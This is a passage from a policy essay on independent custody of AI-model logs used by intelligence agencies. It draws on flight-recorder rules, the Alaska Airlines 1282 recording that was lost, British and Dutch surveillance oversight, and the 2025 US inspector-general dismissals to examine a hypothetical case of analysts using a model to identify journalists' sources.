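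Only a handful of people at the NTSB ever hear a recording. A former chairman, writing for Informa Markets, recalled needing an escort to enter the recorder laboratory despite having a top-secret clearance. Listeners leave their phones outside, sign a nondisclosure agreement and enter their names in a log, so investigators have a short list of suspects if the recording leaks. An AI custodian could keep a nearly identical record of everyone who accesses its logs.

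The usual argument for secrecy is that it keeps evidence available. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, warns in its *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) that people may stop giving investigators information if others can use it for different purposes. It recommends that an authority in each country weigh any such use against the harm to future investigations. Pilots made a similar argument when the FAA proposed longer cockpit recordings. Some feared that crews would censor themselves, even though open talk helps them catch mistakes.

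This argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on experience and reasoning about incentives, and many countries have not put it into law. As of October 2020, ICAO's audits found about 49% compliance worldwide on whether national law protected cockpit recordings from public release and other uses, according to slides on SKYbrary (2020). Protection in the United States is also limited, because the FAA does not control what an airline does with the audio after the agency returns the recorder.

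The ban on penalties suits an investigation into why an aircraft crashed, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an inquiry into CE-0209. The court wants to know who ordered the files, and the supervisors should not escape discipline just because the evidence came from a protected log. A law for AI logs could protect analysts who report their own honest mistakes while letting courts use the log against people who deliberately abuse the model. Investigators would sometimes disagree about whether someone made an honest mistake or abused the model deliberately, so a judge should decide.

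### How the Alaska Airlines recording disappeared

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Its voice recorder worked normally, but it kept only the latest two hours of sound, recording over older sound for as long as the aircraft had power.

Alaska Airlines' manual told the crew to cut power to the cockpit voice recorder once the aircraft was secure, but nobody did so in time to save the audio of the accident. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) puts the accident at 5:12 p.m. and the start of the surviving audio at 6:31 p.m., more than an hour after the landing. The recorder kept only the last two hours of audio, so maintenance staff probably cut the power at about 8:30. They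 would have had to cut it by 7:12 to save the moment the panel came off.

The flight data recorder had kept about 68 hours of measurements, including those from the accident flight. These could show how the cabin lost pressure, but not why the captain and a flight attendant could not hear each other. The investigators knew that the cabin was noisy and that the pilots had made mistakes with their headsets after taking off their oxygen masks. Without the audio, they could not tell whether anything else had gone wrong while the masks were on, so they did not know whether to recommend a change in equipment, procedures or training.

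In October 2018, the NTSB recommended cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. An Air Canada flight had nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco, and the audio was overwritten before the airline understood how serious the incident was. The NTSB lists more than 20 of its investigations since then that were hampered by overwritten audio.

The technology for longer recordings already existed. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021, and according to the FAA, one costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour recorder for a new aircraft. In 2024 Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners from May 2025 and on existing airliners by May 2030. The FAA's rule of February 2026 extended the requirement to other new aircraft, with later deadlines for smaller ones. The FAA did not add its own retrofit requirement, partly because it estimated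 that buying recorders for the current fleet would cost about $582 million.

A 25-hour recorder would have saved the Alaska audio, but it does not help if nobody reports an incident for several days. In July 2026 the FAA advised operators to preserve recordings as soon as possible after a reportable event (AIN's *FAA SAFO Recommends Operators Save CVR Recordings* (2026)). The equivalent for an AI log would be a duty to suspend deletion after a credible complaint, with a retention period long enough for complaints to emerge. That may take years when an agency investigates people in secret, whereas airlines often learn of an incident within hours.

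The NTSB could not have learned from a flight recorder who left the bolts out of the door plug. Boeing's staff had opened the plug at the factory without creating the record that company rules required, and nobody investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened it. The NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing had also recorded over its security footage, which it normally kept for 30 days.

### What an AI investigator would need

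Ezell and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep complete inputs and outputs for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins. They also recommend keeping logs longer where serious harm is more likely, even if nobody has reported any. Building files on named people for a security agency seems an obvious case for the longer period.

Investigators may also need to run the model again. Suppose the analyst in CE-0209 claims that the model proposed three officials as sources without prompting. To test this, an investigator would need the same version of the model, the settings that control randomness, and the information its tools returned in March. Much of this belongs to the vendor. Ezell and colleagues suggest that vendors give investigators supervised access at the vendors' premises, so that a third party could hold the log without also holding a copy of the model.

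The institutions for such work barely exist. Ezell and colleagues note that there is no secure system for sharing sensitive details of AI incidents, and that regulators may lack the skill to analyse them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that incident analysis in AI safety is at an early stage and that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. A new investigator could take custody of logs fairly quickly but might need years to learn to analyse them well. This lack of skill matters less for CE-0209 than it would for a malfunction, because most of the court's questions are about people.

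### British and Dutch oversight bodies

Accident investigators start work only after someone knows there has been an accident, whereas Britain and the Netherlands have standing bodies that inspect secret surveillance without waiting for a complaint. These bodies mostly read records on the agencies' own systems, so they have the access a third-party custodian would have but don't hold the records themselves.

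| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before surveillance | Judicial commissioners approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister does | A separate committee, the TIB, approves many of the services' most intrusive powers |
| Inspection afterwards | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which covers over 600 public bodies | The CTIVD, which covers the civilian and military intelligence services |
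| Access | Agencies must provide any information and assistance the commissioners require | Staff can search the services' systems directly |
| Force of findings | Mostly recommendations; commissioners can refuse warrants | Mostly recommendations; decisions on complaints are binding |

The British office replaced several earlier ones in 2017, including the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office. In 26 inspections during 2014, that earlier office examined 936 interception warrants, equal to about a third of those issued that year, and recorded 60 errors. If ten of the year's warrants had been abusive, inspectors who examined a random third would have had about a 98% chance of seeing at least one of them. In 2015 the office recorded 1,199 errors in obtaining communications data, such as who called whom, and classed 23 as serious. Public bodies must report their own errors, so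 these figures partly depend on how honest and attentive those bodies were.

Even a powerful inspector can miss a problem that the agency does not mention. In February 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told the commissioner that it lacked proper control over intercepted data on one of its computer systems. The commissioner called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014. Inspectors had a legal right to see the system throughout the commissioner's time in office, but nobody had told them about the problem before February 2019.

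The Dutch committee's direct access should make such an omission harder, because its staff can search without asking the services to find the material. The CTIVD mainly publishes investigations of particular subjects, 71 of them by September 2020, so its results are hard to compare with the British error counts. Ministers do not always follow its advice. In 2020 it concluded that the services had to delete large datasets they had kept too long, but ministers made a temporary rule that allowed further use of such data. Two years later, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD used its binding power over complaints to order the services to destroy five datasets. A law in force since July 2024 also gives it binding powers over some cyber operations, and those decisions can be appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

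The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have both had cases very similar to CE-0209. The Dutch civilian intelligence service put two journalists at the newspaper *De Telegraaf* under surveillance to find out who had leaked its documents. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the journalists' rights because no independent body had approved it in advance. The court reasoned that a later review could not restore a source's secrecy once the service knew the name. In Northern Ireland, the police put a suspected source of the journalists Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey under surveillance in 2018. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled this unlawful in December 2024, after the journalists themselves had brought a complaint.

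Both countries now require independent approval for many attempts to identify journalists' sources. But these rules mainly control how an agency obtains information. If the agency already held the telephone and border records in CE-0209, its analysts might be able to ask a model to identify the sources without needing new approval. A law on AI logs should treat that request as an attempt to identify a source, whichever database the model uses.

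### The American dismissals of 2025

A government that wants to hide something may dismiss an overseer who can read everything. On January 24, 2025, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate federal agencies from within. They learned of it from short emails. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required.

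Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that their removal was unlawful but declined to reinstate them, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. The law gave Congress time to object to a removal but did not secure the inspectors' jobs.

Three days after the emails, the White House removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican. Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. The law that created the board does not expressly protect its members from dismissal, but Walton concluded that Congress must have meant to protect them, because they could not otherwise oversee the president's agencies. An appeals court suspended his order that July.

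The removals did not stop all oversight. The board's staff published their account of the FBI's unlogged searches in 2026, though without a vote. The Pentagon's inspector general was among those dismissed, but an acting successor still produced the critical report on Hegseth's Signal messages. Career staff can evidently keep working after their leaders are removed. But an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason to be careful, and every other inspector has seen that they could be dismissed too.

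British law gives stronger protection against dismissal. The government needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament to remove the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, except on a few grounds such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. A government with a large majority could probably win the vote in the Commons, but it would have to argue its case in public. For an AI log, the law should also specify what happens to the records when the custodian's post is empty. It could require a court to take custody automatically, so that dismissing the custodian would not give the government control of the log.

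### A concentrated target, clearances and capture

If one third party kept the prompts of every intelligence service, a single break-in could expose all of them. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records of background investigations covering 21.5 million people from a central store at its personnel agency. In 2013 a presidential review group suggested that a private third party hold Americans' phone records, which would have created a similar target.

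If the custodian held only hashes or a sealed copy of the logs, a thief could steal little of use. But the custodian could then no longer read the prompts, and reading them is the main reason to have a custodian.

A delayed copy is a better compromise for some agencies. The agency would send the custodian a hash of the logs every evening, which would expose any later rewriting, and the full text 60 days later. A thief who broke into the custodian's store would get old prompts, which are much less useful for warning a suspect or disrupting an operation. The agency could still destroy the text during the 60 days, but it would have to explain why it had nothing to deliver. The delay would not protect a counter-espionage case that runs for years, so the logs from such a case might have to stay in the agency's building, where the custodian's staff would read them.

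People who read the logs also need security clearances, which usually come from the government they oversee. If the government withdraws a clearance from a member of the custodian's staff, that person should be able to appeal to a court and keep their access until the court decides.

The custodian's costs depend on how much of the logs its staff read. Suppose an agency's 1,000 analysts each send 50 prompts a day, and a reader needs one minute per prompt. Reading all 50,000 would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. Reading a 1% sample would take about one person, but a minute per prompt is enough time to notice the word "reporter" and too little to find out whether an espionage case is real. The custodian would have to use software to pick out sensitive subjects and have its staff spend their time on the related case files.

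Capture is harder to prevent, because experienced reviewers often come from the agencies and may share their assumptions. Reviewers also depend on the agencies' cooperation every day, while the journalists they protect don't know the reviewers exist. Fixed terms, staff from outside intelligence work and published totals would help. It would also help if a court or parliamentary committee checked a few of the custodian's decisions each year, including some in which the custodian found nothing wrong.

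### The journalists' files under third-party custody

Suppose the law gives a standing oversight body hashes of the log in CE-0209 every evening and a copy of the log after 60 days. In May its software flags the first prompts about newspaper employees. A reviewer sees the case number and the supervisor's approval, as the ministry's auditors would have, but this reviewer can also demand the espionage file. The file contains a complaint about leaks and nothing that points to a foreign state.

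The body orders the analysts to stop and reports the case to a court. The judge can now get answers in May to questions the court would otherwise have asked in November. But the agency already has the names of three probable sources, and only an independent approval in March could have prevented that.

In a worse version, the government dismisses the head of the oversight body in April and leaves the post empty. The body still receives copies of the logs, but its remaining staff have no authority to demand the espionage file. If the law moves custody to a court when the post is vacant, the log is still available in November. Otherwise the minister can appoint an acting head, who tells the judge that the prompts are secret.
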